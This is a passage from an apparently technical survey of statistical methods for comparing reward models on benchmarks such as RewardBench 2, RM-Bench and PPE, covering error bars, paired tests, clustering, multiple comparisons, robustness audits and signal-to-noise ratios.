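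Because the six domains count equally, Precise Instruction Following, Maths and Ties account for about 91% of the variance (the square of the standard error) even though they contain only 24% of the items. If every item counted equally, the standard error would be 0.69 points. Doubling the number of items in these three small domains would take 445 new items and lower the standard error from 1.08 to 0.80, while doubling the three large domains would take 1,420 and lower it only to 1.06.

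This calculation treats Ties as an accuracy, although part of the Ties score depends on the gaps between scores. The formula tends to overstate the error when items can earn fractional marks, as Miller (2024) notes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language model tests. The effect here is small. Even if the true variance in Ties were half as large, the overall standard error would still be 0.98.

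### Small domains and near-perfect scores

The bell curve is a poor approximation for short tests, because the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies it only for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, about as many as Ties has, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

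That shortfall corresponds to an interval about 10% too narrow. Widening the margin on the overall RewardBench 2 score by the same proportion would only raise it from 2.1 to 2.3 points. The warning matters more for individual domains, and most when a model gets nearly everything right. On RewardBench, for example, FsfairX made two mistakes in 358 Chat items, and the usual formula gives an interval of 98.7% to 100.2%, which extends above the maximum possible score. For a model with no mistakes, the formula gives a standard error of zero.

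Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For FsfairX, this gives 98.0% to 99.8%. The Bayesian version starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, then updates on the results to give a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + (number right) and 1 + (number wrong). Its interval for FsfairX is almost identical.

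### Two models, the same 1,000 items

A leaderboard tests all its reward models on the same questions. An unusually hard set of questions lowers the scores of any two models and may hardly change the gap between them, so an error bar for the gap should use both models' results on each question.

Suppose reward model A gets 750 of 1,000 items right and reward model B gets 740.

| | B right | B wrong |
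|---|---|---|
| A right | 695 | 55 |
| A wrong | 45 | 205 |

The models agree on 900 items, which add nothing to the gap. Give each item a difference of +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average difference is 10/1,000, or 1.0 point. With b items that only A gets right and c that only B gets right, the standard error is

SE(gap) = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(100 − 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.010

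The gap is therefore 1.0 point with a standard error of 1.0. Its 95% interval runs from −1.0 to 3.0, so B could plausibly be the better model.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the disagreements. If the two models were equally good, each of the 100 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin toss. The test statistic is

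(b − c)² / (b + c) = 10² / 100 = 1.0

The test statistic has to exceed 3.84 for significance at the 5% level. A fair coin tossed 100 times splits 55 to 45 or more unevenly about 37% of the time, so the exact p-value is 0.37.

The table shows why we can't judge the gap by whether the two models' error bars overlap, as many people would. In every row, A scores 75.0 and B scores 74.0, each with a separate 95% interval of ±2.7 points, so the bars always overlap.

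| Only A right | Only B right | Gap | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.03 |
| 55 | 45 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.37 |
| 195 | 185 | 1.0 | 1.9 | −2.8 to 4.8 | 0.64 |

The separate intervals overlap heavily in all three rows, but the first row still gives good evidence that A is better. A small gap can distinguish two models that disagree on only 18 items, perhaps because they share a base model and most of their training data. The last row shows what to expect when the models' mistakes are unrelated.

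Requiring two 95% confidence intervals not to overlap is too strict a criterion for a real difference, even when the two models are scored on different benchmark items. If both scores have a standard error of s, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.92s, although a gap of 2.77s is significant at the 5% level.

When item-level results aren't available, Miller gives a formula that needs only the two standard errors and the correlation r between the models' item scores:

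SE(gap) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B)

LMUnit's standard error on RewardBench 2 is 1.05 points, close to the Skywork classifier's 1.08. If their results were uncorrelated, the 2.0-point gap between them would have a standard error of 1.5. A correlation of 0.5 in each domain would lower that to 1.1, giving an interval from about −0.1 to 4.1. At a correlation of 0.6, the interval would just exclude zero. The evidence for first place is therefore borderline. Readers could calculate the correlation for any pair of models included in the Stanford lab's collection of item-level results.

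The same variance helps determine how many items a test needs. Miller aims for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If two models disagree on 10% of items, the test needs about 7,800 items to detect a true gap of one point and about 2,000 to detect a gap of two points. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 each have fewer than 3,000 items, too few to reliably detect a one-point gap between such models.

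### The bootstrap

Some scores have no simple formula for the standard error, especially when they combine weights, partial credit and several domains. The bootstrap handles these by imitating new tests. For RewardBench 2, it works as follows:

1. Draw 475 Factuality items at random from the original 475, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same within each of the other domains.
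2. Calculate both models' overall scores on that draw, and the gap between them.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the gaps form the interval.

Both models must use the same draw each time, or the comparison loses the benefit of pairing. In the 1,000-item example, the bootstrap gives nearly the same interval as the formula, about −1.0 to 3.0.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary when a formula exists. The bootstrap also doesn't solve the problem of small tests, because it can only resample the items already in the test. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, both bootstrap and standard intervals were too narrow on small tests.

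### The same coding problem in six languages

These formulas need adjusting when questions come in groups. RewardBench has 984 coding items but only 164 coding problems, each written in six programming languages. A reward model that misses a bug in the Python version will often miss it in the Java version too, so the second result adds less information than a new problem would.

Statisticians call such a group a cluster. If every cluster has m items and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

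design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

The design effect rises from 1 at ρ = 0, where the 984 items count in full, to 6 at ρ = 1, where they carry as much information as 164 independent items.

A realistic value probably lies in between. Miller measured the effect for Anthropic's models on MGSM, a test with 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. Allowing for clusters raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, a factor of 1.88, which implies that ρ was about 0.28. If RewardBench's coding items had the same correlation, their design effect would be 1 + 5 · 0.28 = 2.4, and they would carry about as much information as 410 separate problems. For a reward model with 93% accuracy on code, the standard error would rise from 0.8 to 1.3 points.

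Solving maths questions in several languages is a different task from spotting bugs, so this is only a rough guide. With item-level results, nobody has to guess ρ. The clustered standard error is

SE(clustered) = √(Σ (sum of the deviations in a cluster)²) / n

where an item's deviation is its result minus the overall average, and Σ adds up all the clusters. To compare two models, replace each result with the difference between them.

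Code makes up only a ninth of RewardBench's final score, so the correction matters mainly for claims about code. It matters more for RM-Bench, whose 1,381 prompts produce 12,429 comparisons, nine from each prompt. Treating these as independent could greatly overstate the test's precision. In Miller's most extreme case, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for clustering tripled the standard error. The simplest remedy for RM-Bench is to give each prompt a single score, the share of its nine comparisons that the model gets right.

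### Repeating a judge's verdicts

Miller advises against setting a model's temperature to zero just to reduce the standard error, and the same reasoning applies to generative judges.

Suppose a judge's chances of picking the right answer at normal temperature are spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. Differences between questions then contribute 1/12 to the variance of its results, and random sampling contributes 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the judge always gives its more likely verdict, so it is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. This removes the sampling noise but raises the variance between questions to 1/4, so the total is unchanged.

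Averaging several verdicts per question at normal temperature reduces the total variance. Two verdicts cut it by a third and four cut it by half, but no number can cut it by more than two thirds. For judges that answer in a single token, using that token's probability reduces the variance as much as averaging unlimited verdicts would.

### How many runs does each recipe need?

Everything so far compares finished models. A developer who wants to know whether a new loss function or dataset is better has to compare recipes, and one trained model is a sample of one from its recipe. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* gives the standard formula for the number of training runs:

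runs per recipe = 2 · ((z₁ + z₂) · σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true gap to detect. The constant z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the gap or 1.28 for a 90% chance.

With σ = 0.7, close to the estimate from the two pairs of matching 8B classifiers, detecting a one-point gain requires 2 · (2.8 · 0.7 / 1)² = 7.7 runs, which rounds up to 8.

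| True gap | σ = 0.7, 80% chance | σ = 0.7, 90% chance | σ = 1.1, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 point | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.5 points | 31 | 42 | 76 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. The formula assumes the developer already knows σ. Estimating σ from the same runs adds about one run per recipe.

Comparing two recipes with eight runs each requires training 16 reward models. The 120 that Malik and colleagues trained would be enough for seven such comparisons. With only one run of each recipe and σ = 0.7, the observed gap would have to exceed 1.96 · √2 · 0.7, or 1.9 points, to be significant.

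Matching the seeds may reduce the number of runs needed. The developer runs both recipes with seed 1, then both with seed 2, and so on, and analyses the difference within each pair. If the paired scores have a correlation of r, the number of runs needed is multiplied by 1 − r, so a correlation of 0.5 would halve it. But sharing a seed doesn't guarantee any correlation. For example, two recipes with different datasets can't use the same examples in the same order.

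More runs don't make up for too few items. Eight runs per recipe can show which recipe does better on the 102 Ties items, but the other might do better on a different 102. To allow for this, the developer can average each item's results over all the runs of a recipe and apply the paired formula to those averages.

### Which source of noise is larger?

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* finds that training noise is about twice the item-sampling error. This seems to conflict with another 2026 paper, *VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models understand footage from fixed cameras and calls item sampling the dominant source of uncertainty.

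| | *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | Bhat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the new seed changed | The training of the model | The running of one trained model |
| Number of runs | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 4.4 points | 0.1 to 0.4 points on five tasks |
| Margin from item sampling | ±3.4 points | ±2.3 to ±7.6 points on the same tasks |

The two results are compatible because the runs measure different things. Bhat and colleagues ran the same copy of Qwen3-VL-8B three times at temperature zero, so they measured inference noise, which should be small. When both are expressed as standard errors, their item-sampling error was roughly 4 to 15 times as large as the inference noise. They did not retrain the model, so their results can't show how item-sampling error compares with training-run variance.

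The standard deviation of 4.4 points is very uncertain. The three training runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, so nearly all of the spread comes from one bad run. The model from that run failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. With only three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 28 points. The paper is good evidence that a training run can go badly wrong by chance, but weak evidence for any fixed ratio between the two kinds of noise.

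For reward models on RewardBench 2, the error from item sampling and the spread between training seeds look similar in size. Item sampling gives the top score a standard error of 1.08 points, and estimates of the spread between seeds range from about 0.6 to 1.1 points. The spread between seeds matters when choosing between two training recipes, but not when choosing between two downloaded models.

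### Twenty comparisons, one false alarm

A 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single comparison. If a team makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good models, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Comparing the top model on RewardBench 2 with the 20 others in Malik and colleagues' list lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so a significant lead must be at least 3.0 standard errors instead of 1.96. If the standard error of each gap is about 1.1 points, as it would be for Skywork and LMUnit with a correlation of 0.5, the required lead rises from 2.2 points to 3.3. The Skywork classifier leads second place by 2.0 points and third by 3.6, so its lead is significant over every model except the one in second place. Testing all 210 pairs of models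 would raise the required lead to about 4 points.

Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms as Bonferroni and misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values from m comparisons and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose three new loss functions have p-values of 0.004, 0.020 and 0.030 against the standard one. Bonferroni requires each to be below 0.0167, so only the first passes. Holm's thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three pass. With either method, m has to include comparisons the team ran but left out of its paper.

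A leaderboard can also show the range of ranks that the data allow for each model instead of a single rank. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) does this for a test in which models choose the dictionary meaning of a word in a sentence. The best model scores 95.6% on 4,861 items, but paired tests find no significant difference among the top three model families.

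Their work also found wrong labels, a source of error that none of these formulas covers. When three lexicographers reviewed 363 suspicious items in an earlier version of the test, they changed 211 labels and removed another 56 items. The changed labels alone amount to 4% of the test, enough to reorder models that are a point apart. A reward model's score on Factuality, where most labels depend on two language models agreeing, could have the same problem.

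### Intervals and matched comparisons in practice

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. Each question has two otherwise good answers, one that meets the user's requirements and one designed not to. The benchmark has 2,830 items in three domains of similar size, so no small domain dominates the error. It has only one question per user, so items aren't clustered by user.

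These are the scores of four of the models, with 95% margins calculated from the number of items.

| Reward model | Arts, 767 items | Lifestyle, 989 items | Society, 1,074 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4 ± 3.2 | 75.9 ± 2.7 | 75.5 ± 2.6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 66.0 ± 3.4 | 71.7 ± 2.8 | 75.0 ± 2.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 ± 3.3 | 67.0 ± 2.9 | 71.9 ± 2.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 1B | 62.1 ± 3.4 | 70.8 ± 2.8 | 67.9 ± 2.8 |

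Gemini leads InternLM2 7B by 6.4 points on Arts but by only 0.6 points, or six items, on Society. On Lifestyle, the smallest Skywork model beats the 8B one by 3.7 points, which would be a surprising reversal. Without the item-level results, the standard error of that gap is 2.1 points, so the reversal could be due to chance. A paired test might well show whether it is, since the two models share their training data.

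Matched comparisons can also show whether a method works across several models. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to explain why a reward model prefers one answer to another. They test each explanation by rewriting the answers. Adding the described feature to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's score. They then use the results of such tests for a further stage of DPO training.

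They tried three explainers, before and after DPO, on each of three reward models, which gives nine matched comparisons. The share of explanations that passed both tests rose in all nine, by 4.9 to 16.1 points, with an average gain of 11.0. If the nine results were independent, the standard error of this average would be 1.3 points. But the gains depend on the reward model, averaging 13.7, 12.8 and 6.6 points for the three, so the nine results form three clusters. Using just those three averages raises the standard error to 2.2 points. With so few clusters, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors on each side of the average, from 1.4 to 20.7 points.

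## Reward Auditor and signal-to-noise ratios: two proposals for more reliable comparisons

Paired tests such as McNemar's compare how many items two reward models get right, so they miss any change that doesn't affect which answer scores higher. Suppose a typo in the prompt cuts a reward model's margin from 3 to 1. The model still gets the pair right, but its predicted chance that people prefer the chosen answer falls from 95% to 73%. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of loss instead of measuring accuracy. It checks whether a model's confidence in the right answer falls systematically when the text changes in realistic ways.

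### From one altered pair to a p-value

Reward Auditor alters text in ten ways, many of them similar to those in reWordBench. Five change the prompt: quotation marks, odd punctuation, a random username, a random web link and typing errors. The other five change the answers: synonyms, expansion, Markdown formatting, translation, and a combination of translation, expansion and Markdown.

Confidence here means σ(margin), the Bradley-Terry probability for the chosen answer. These invented figures show the test on five pairs.

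| Pair | Confidence, original | Confidence, altered | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 |

The average fall is 0.072, and the five changes have a standard deviation of 0.063. Two quantities follow:

effect size = average fall / standard deviation of the changes = 1.14

t = effect size · √N = 1.14 · √5 = 2.56

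The effect size measures severity, and t measures the strength of the evidence. The null hypothesis is that the alteration has no systematic effect, so a rise in confidence is as likely as a fall of the same size. All 32 ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the five changes would then be equally likely. Only two of them give a t of 2.56 or more: the actual result, and the one where pair 4 falls as well. The p-value is therefore 2/32, or about 0.06. A real test has far too many combinations to list, so the program draws B of them at random. If c of those give a t at least as large as the actual one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1).

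The test detects only falls in confidence, so a rise never counts against a model. A reward model fails only if the p-value is below the chosen threshold and the effect size is above a tolerance that the user sets. Zang and colleagues give no default tolerance, and the failure counts below use significance alone.

### Correcting for ten tests

With ten tests per model, false alarms become a problem again. Bonferroni's and Holm's methods limit the chance of even one false alarm. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. It compares the smallest of L p-values with 0.05/L, the second smallest with 2 · 0.05/L, and so on, then flags every result up to the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold.

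Reward Auditor uses a grouped version, because real failures may be more common among altered answers than among altered prompts. Each test gets a weight w, the estimated probability that it has nothing to find. The procedure looks for the largest k for which at least k of the p-values satisfy

p ≤ 0.05 · k / (L · w)

Suppose the five prompt tests have p-values of 0.040, 0.20, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85, and the five answer tests have 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.028 and 0.30. The ordinary procedure flags three results, because the fourth smallest p-value, 0.028, exceeds its threshold of 0.020 and no larger p-value meets its own threshold. The grouped version gives the prompt tests a weight of 1 and the answer tests a weight of 0.4. At k = 4, its thresholds are 0.020 for prompts and 0.050 for answers, and four p-values pass. For every larger k, fewer than k p-values pass, so the grouped version flags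 four results. Holm's method would flag two, and using no correction would flag five.

The extra discovery depends on good weights, which the procedure estimates from the data. The paper proves an upper limit on the false discovery rate, but for ten tests at the 5% level that limit is at least 39%, even under the most favourable assumptions. The actual rate may be much lower, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

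### Which reward models failed

Zang's team audited 26 reward models, mostly classifiers, on RM-Bench. In the chat domain, 22 of them had at least one significant fall (the paper's text gives 80.7%, which would be 21 models).

| Alteration | Models with a significant fall in chat | Largest effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: quotation marks | 2 | 0.31 |
| Prompt: odd punctuation | 3 | 0.25 |
| Prompt: username | 12 | 0.51 |
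| Prompt: web link | 13 | 0.53 |
| Prompt: typing errors | 11 | 0.39 |
| Answers: longer | 4 | 0.77 |
| Answers: Markdown | 9 | 0.91 |
| Answers: synonyms | 20 | 0.45 |
| Answers: translation | 22 | 0.74 |
| Answers: translation, longer, Markdown | 11 | 0.70 |

The four models that failed none of the ten tests were Starling-RM-34B, Tülu 2 DPO 13B and the two Skywork models built on Gemma 2 27B. The 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model that leads the classifiers on RewardBench 2 failed six.

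Some of these drops in confidence may be reasonable. An English speaker has little use for either of two Chinese answers, so a weaker preference between them is hardly a fault. The rewriting can also change the content. In the paper's example of synonyms, a Danish "roast beef dish" becomes roasted pork belly, which corrects a mistake. In its example of a longer answer, the solution to a calendar problem changes from Tuesday, which is right, to Wednesday. If the rewriting often repairs rejected answers or damages chosen ones, a good reward model's confidence should fall. Usernames and links are safer evidence because they leave the question and both answers unchanged.

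The next table counts significant results by domain. Each row covers 260 tests, ten for each model. Without any correction, about 13 of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

| Test items | Models with a significant fall | Significant falls |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench chat | 22 | 107 |
| RM-Bench safety, harmless requests | 21 | 113 |
| RM-Bench safety, harmful requests | 19 | 90 |
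| RM-Bench maths | 10 | 28 |
| RM-Bench code | 8 | 16 |
| RewardBench 2 maths | 21 | 96 |

The last row casts doubt on Zang and colleagues' conclusion that reward models are robust in maths and code and fragile in chat and safety. When answers became longer or gained Markdown, no model had a significant fall on RM-Bench maths, but 12 and 15 models respectively did on RewardBench 2 maths. A likelier explanation for the low counts in RM-Bench's maths and code is that many reward models do little better than guessing there, so their confidence has little room to fall. InternLM2 7B, which had the best maths score in the original RM-Bench results, failed six of the ten maths tests, more than any other model.

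On safety prompts, an alteration can make a model favour compliance or refusal more in general. Putting quotation marks around the prompt raised InternLM2 20B's confidence in the right answer to harmless requests (effect size −1.00) and lowered it on harmful ones (0.54). Both changes favour compliance, but only the drop on harmful requests counts as a failure under the one-sided test.

### Does the audit predict training results?

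The team used PPO to train two policies with each of ten reward models, five rated low-risk in the chat audit and five rated high-risk. One policy trained on ordinary text, and the other trained on altered prompts with instructions to answer in altered styles. GPT-4o then compared the two policies' answers to 100 prompts. The audit's risk score had a rank correlation of −0.88 with the altered policy's win rate, so the alterations tended to do more harm when the reward model was high-risk. The change in the reward model's accuracy had a correlation of only −0.26 with the win rate.

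With only ten reward models, the 95% intervals for the correlations are wide: roughly −0.97 to −0.56 for risk and −0.77 to 0.44 for accuracy. Choosing models from the two ends of the scale also tends to inflate a correlation. The accuracy figures look odd too, because quotation marks supposedly changed the accuracy of SOLAR 10.7B by 51 points while barely affecting its confidence. That could happen only if most of those pairs were near-ties or large changes elsewhere cancelled out.

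Another limitation is that the experiment measures only how much a policy loses when training uses the same kinds of alteration as the audit. A poor reward model that produced two equally poor policies would do very well on this measure. The result supports using the audit to anticipate problems with messy text, but it doesn't show that the audit predicts policy quality better than ordinary accuracy does.

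### A significant fall can be tiny

Because t is the effect size multiplied by √N, any real fall in confidence becomes statistically significant if the test has enough pairs. With 10,000 pairs, an effect size of 0.02 gives a t of 2. The published tables already include some very small failures. For Eurus-RM-7B, odd punctuation in harmful requests has an effect size of 0.085, which is marked as significant at the 1% level. If the changes follow a bell curve, confidence fell on about 53% of the pairs and rose on 47%.

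The effect size is an imperfect guide to severity too, because it divides the average fall by the spread of the changes. A reward model that loses about one percentage point of confidence on nearly every pair, with a standard deviation of one point, has an effect size of 1.0. Another that loses 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 40, has an effect size of 0.25, although it probably reverses far more preferences. Reporting the average fall in points and the number of reversed pairs would make the results easier to interpret.

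### Signal and noise: rating the benchmark

Developers often compare training recipes on small models and use the best one to train a large model. Some benchmarks are much more useful than others for choosing that recipe. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to identify those benchmarks using little compute.

Signal is the spread of scores among models trained with similar amounts of computing power. Noise is how much one model's score moves between its last few checkpoints, the copies saved during training:

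signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation over the final checkpoints / average score

If a set of small models scores between 30 and 36 with an average of 33, the signal is 0.18. If a typical model's last checkpoints average 33 with a standard deviation of 0.6, the noise is 0.018 and the ratio is 10.

The ratio matters because noise can reverse the order of two models. If the true gap between them equals half the standard deviation of the noise, one measurement of each gives the right order 64% of the time. This rises to 76% when the gap equals the standard deviation and 92% when it is twice as large. Neither a wide spread of scores nor low noise is enough by itself, because reliability depends on how large the gaps between models are relative to the noise.

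The team tested this with 25 training datasets, using models of 60 to 750 million parameters to predict how the datasets would rank at about one billion parameters. Decision accuracy is the share of dataset pairs that the small and large models rank in the same order, so guessing would get 50%. Across benchmarks, decision accuracy correlated with the signal-to-noise ratio at 0.79, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

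Checkpoints serve as a substitute for repeated training. Heineman and colleagues trained ten one-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between these runs, with r² values of 0.82 and 0.86. That justifies using checkpoints to rank benchmarks by noise, but the two kinds of noise may still differ in size.

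### Three remedies

Replacing right-or-wrong scoring with bits per byte was the most effective remedy. Bits per byte measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, adjusted for the answer's length. The table gives signal-to-noise ratios for one-billion-parameter models, and decision accuracy when 150-million-parameter models are used to predict how the larger models rank.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score → bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score → bits per byte |
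|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, maths | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46.0 → 76.7 |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51.0 → 90.0 |
| MBPP, code | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68.3 → 95.3 |
| ARC Challenge, science | 6.6 → 44.8 | 83.3 → 95.0 |
| SQuAD, reading | 23.8 → 29.0 | 59.7 → 61.7 |

Small models solve almost none of the maths problems, so their usual scores are little help in telling which model is better. SQuAD is an exception to the general pattern because it has a high signal-to-noise ratio but leads to poor decisions. Its ratio is for the one-billion-parameter models, so the small models' scores could still be noisy or too close together.

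Averaging the scores of several final checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. On most individual benchmarks, decision accuracy changed by about a point or less, and on a few it fell.

The third remedy is to drop noisy parts of a benchmark. On MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, the 16 with the highest signal-to-noise ratios gave decisions 2.6 points more accurate than the full test. Low ratios might also indicate bad questions. Of the 20 subjects with wrong labels or other errors in at least 5% of questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This evidence is weak, because about seven would be expected there by chance.

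### Reward models: a method still to be tried

All 30 of Heineman and colleagues' benchmarks test general language models on knowledge, maths and code. No published study seems to have calculated their signal-to-noise ratio for a reward-model benchmark. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) uses a related ratio, the average score divided by its standard deviation, to help choose tests for a Hindi language model. *Thomson* (2026), which is closer to reward models, compares how much a judge's scores vary between answers to the same prompt with how much they vary when the judge rescores one answer. This ratio helped predict whether a reward would improve during reinforcement learning, though the paper calls it an imperfect diagnostic.

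The original method should transfer to reward models with some changes. Training a reward model takes much less compute than pretraining a language model, so developers could measure noise across training runs with different seeds instead of across checkpoints. They could also replace accuracy with a continuous measure such as σ(margin), as Reward Auditor does, provided they account for differences in score scale.

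The signal-to-noise ratio depends on which reward models are compared. Among the 8B classifiers that the RewardBench 2 team trained on different base models and datasets, six have average scores ranging from 63.5 to 72.8. Dividing that 9.3-point range by the standard deviation of 0.7 between seeds gives a ratio of about 13. The five best loss functions in the first Skywork study span only 0.5 points on the original RewardBench, so with similar noise their ratio would be below 1. A benchmark can therefore be reliable enough for choosing a dataset but too noisy for choosing a loss function. Extreme models can also inflate the ratio. Adding the classifier with reversed preferences, which scored 6.1, would raise the first ratio from 13 to 95 without making it any easier to choose between ordinary recipes.

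A high ratio also doesn't show that the difference matters. Scores on RewardBench's maths pairs spanned about 90 points, but much of that spread came from the format of the solutions.

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, include importance explicitly. They model a developer who responds to whatever a benchmark rewards, and derive the best weight for an item. For a single item, it is

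weight = w · x / (x + r · s)

Here w is the value of the ability to society, x is how readily effort improves the ability, s is the variance of the score, and r is the developer's aversion to risk. Less noise moves the weight closer to w, but if w is zero, the weight is zero however precise the measurement. Haupt and colleagues estimated w for a set of general benchmarks from a survey of 1,500 workers about where they want AI to take over tasks and where they want to stay involved. By that standard, the maths benchmarks all ranked below other items, though a company building a maths tutor would choose a different w.

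## Do benchmark scores predict the results of training?

Most developers test reward models because they want to train a good policy. The surest test is to train a policy with each candidate and compare the results, but this takes far too much compute to do routinely. A benchmark needs much less, but it works as a substitute only if reward models with higher scores tend to produce better policies. Several groups have tested this by training policies with many different reward models.

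### Nine policies judged by people

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and compared reward models' scores on it with the public's opinion of the policies they were used to train. One part of PPE contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, where 6,120 people compared answers from 20 leading models. The other contains 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of general knowledge, science, maths, coding and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 answers, and a program can check whether each answer is right. All 32 come from the same model, so a reward model has to detect mistakes that one model makes naturally, much as it would in RLHF.

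For the training experiment, the team chose nine reward models that did well on RewardBench. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. Each preference pair consisted of the highest-scoring answer, as the chosen one, and a rejected answer from a randomly drawn rank, the same for every reward model. The team used DPO to train one policy on each reward model's pairs. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared these policies and a few unmodified models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

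| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE's checkable answers, % | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 60 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61 | 1189 |
| None (the starting model) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | 56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 61 | 1172 |

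The best policy leads the worst by 44 Arena points, so it would win about 56% of votes between the two. Each score has a 95% interval of roughly ±10 points, so the four policies that scored below the starting model may be no worse than it. But they are clearly worse than the top few, and one of them was trained with the Skywork 27B reward model, which led the RewardBench leaderboard a month later. Across the nine policies, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with Arena scores.

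Simple accuracy on the human votes predicted the results of training best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any area. How well a reward model ranked the 20 chatbots overall barely predicted the results.

Nine policies are very few for estimating a correlation. The usual interval comes from converting the correlation r to

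z = ½ · log((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n policies. For r = 0.8 and n = 9, z is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.41, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.30 to 1.90. Converting back gives a correlation between 0.29 and 0.96. The true relationship could be weak or nearly perfect.

Even that interval is too optimistic for a correlation picked as the best of many. Frick and colleagues compared more than 70 combinations of metric and subject with the same nine outcomes. With nine policies, a metric unrelated to policy quality has a 5% chance of a correlation stronger than 0.67, positive or negative, so a few such results would be unsurprising. Removing one policy can also change a correlation substantially. The accuracies in the table correlate at 0.60 with the Arena scores, but at only 0.33 without Athene 70B.

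The human-vote part of PPE also had an advantage, because its votes, most of the training prompts and the final judges all came from Chatbot Arena. This part may be less useful to a developer whose users have different tastes. Frick and Li had helped develop the Athene models, which took the top two places, although the blind voting protects against favouritism.

### RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 sampling

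Best-of-N sampling takes less compute to test than training because the policy doesn't change. Malik and colleagues report that the scores of RMB, another benchmark from 2024, were checked this way, and they did the same for RewardBench 2 on a larger scale. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. They then selected the answers that each of 113 reward models scored highest.

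A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average score, across seven tests, of the answers it picked. The confidence interval would be 0.82 to 0.91 if the 113 models were independent, but it should be wider because many of them are variants of the same recipe. Factuality was the domain most closely correlated with the overall results, and Maths predicted results in maths and coding well. Focus and Ties were less predictive, but none of the seven tests directly measures the abilities those two domains cover.

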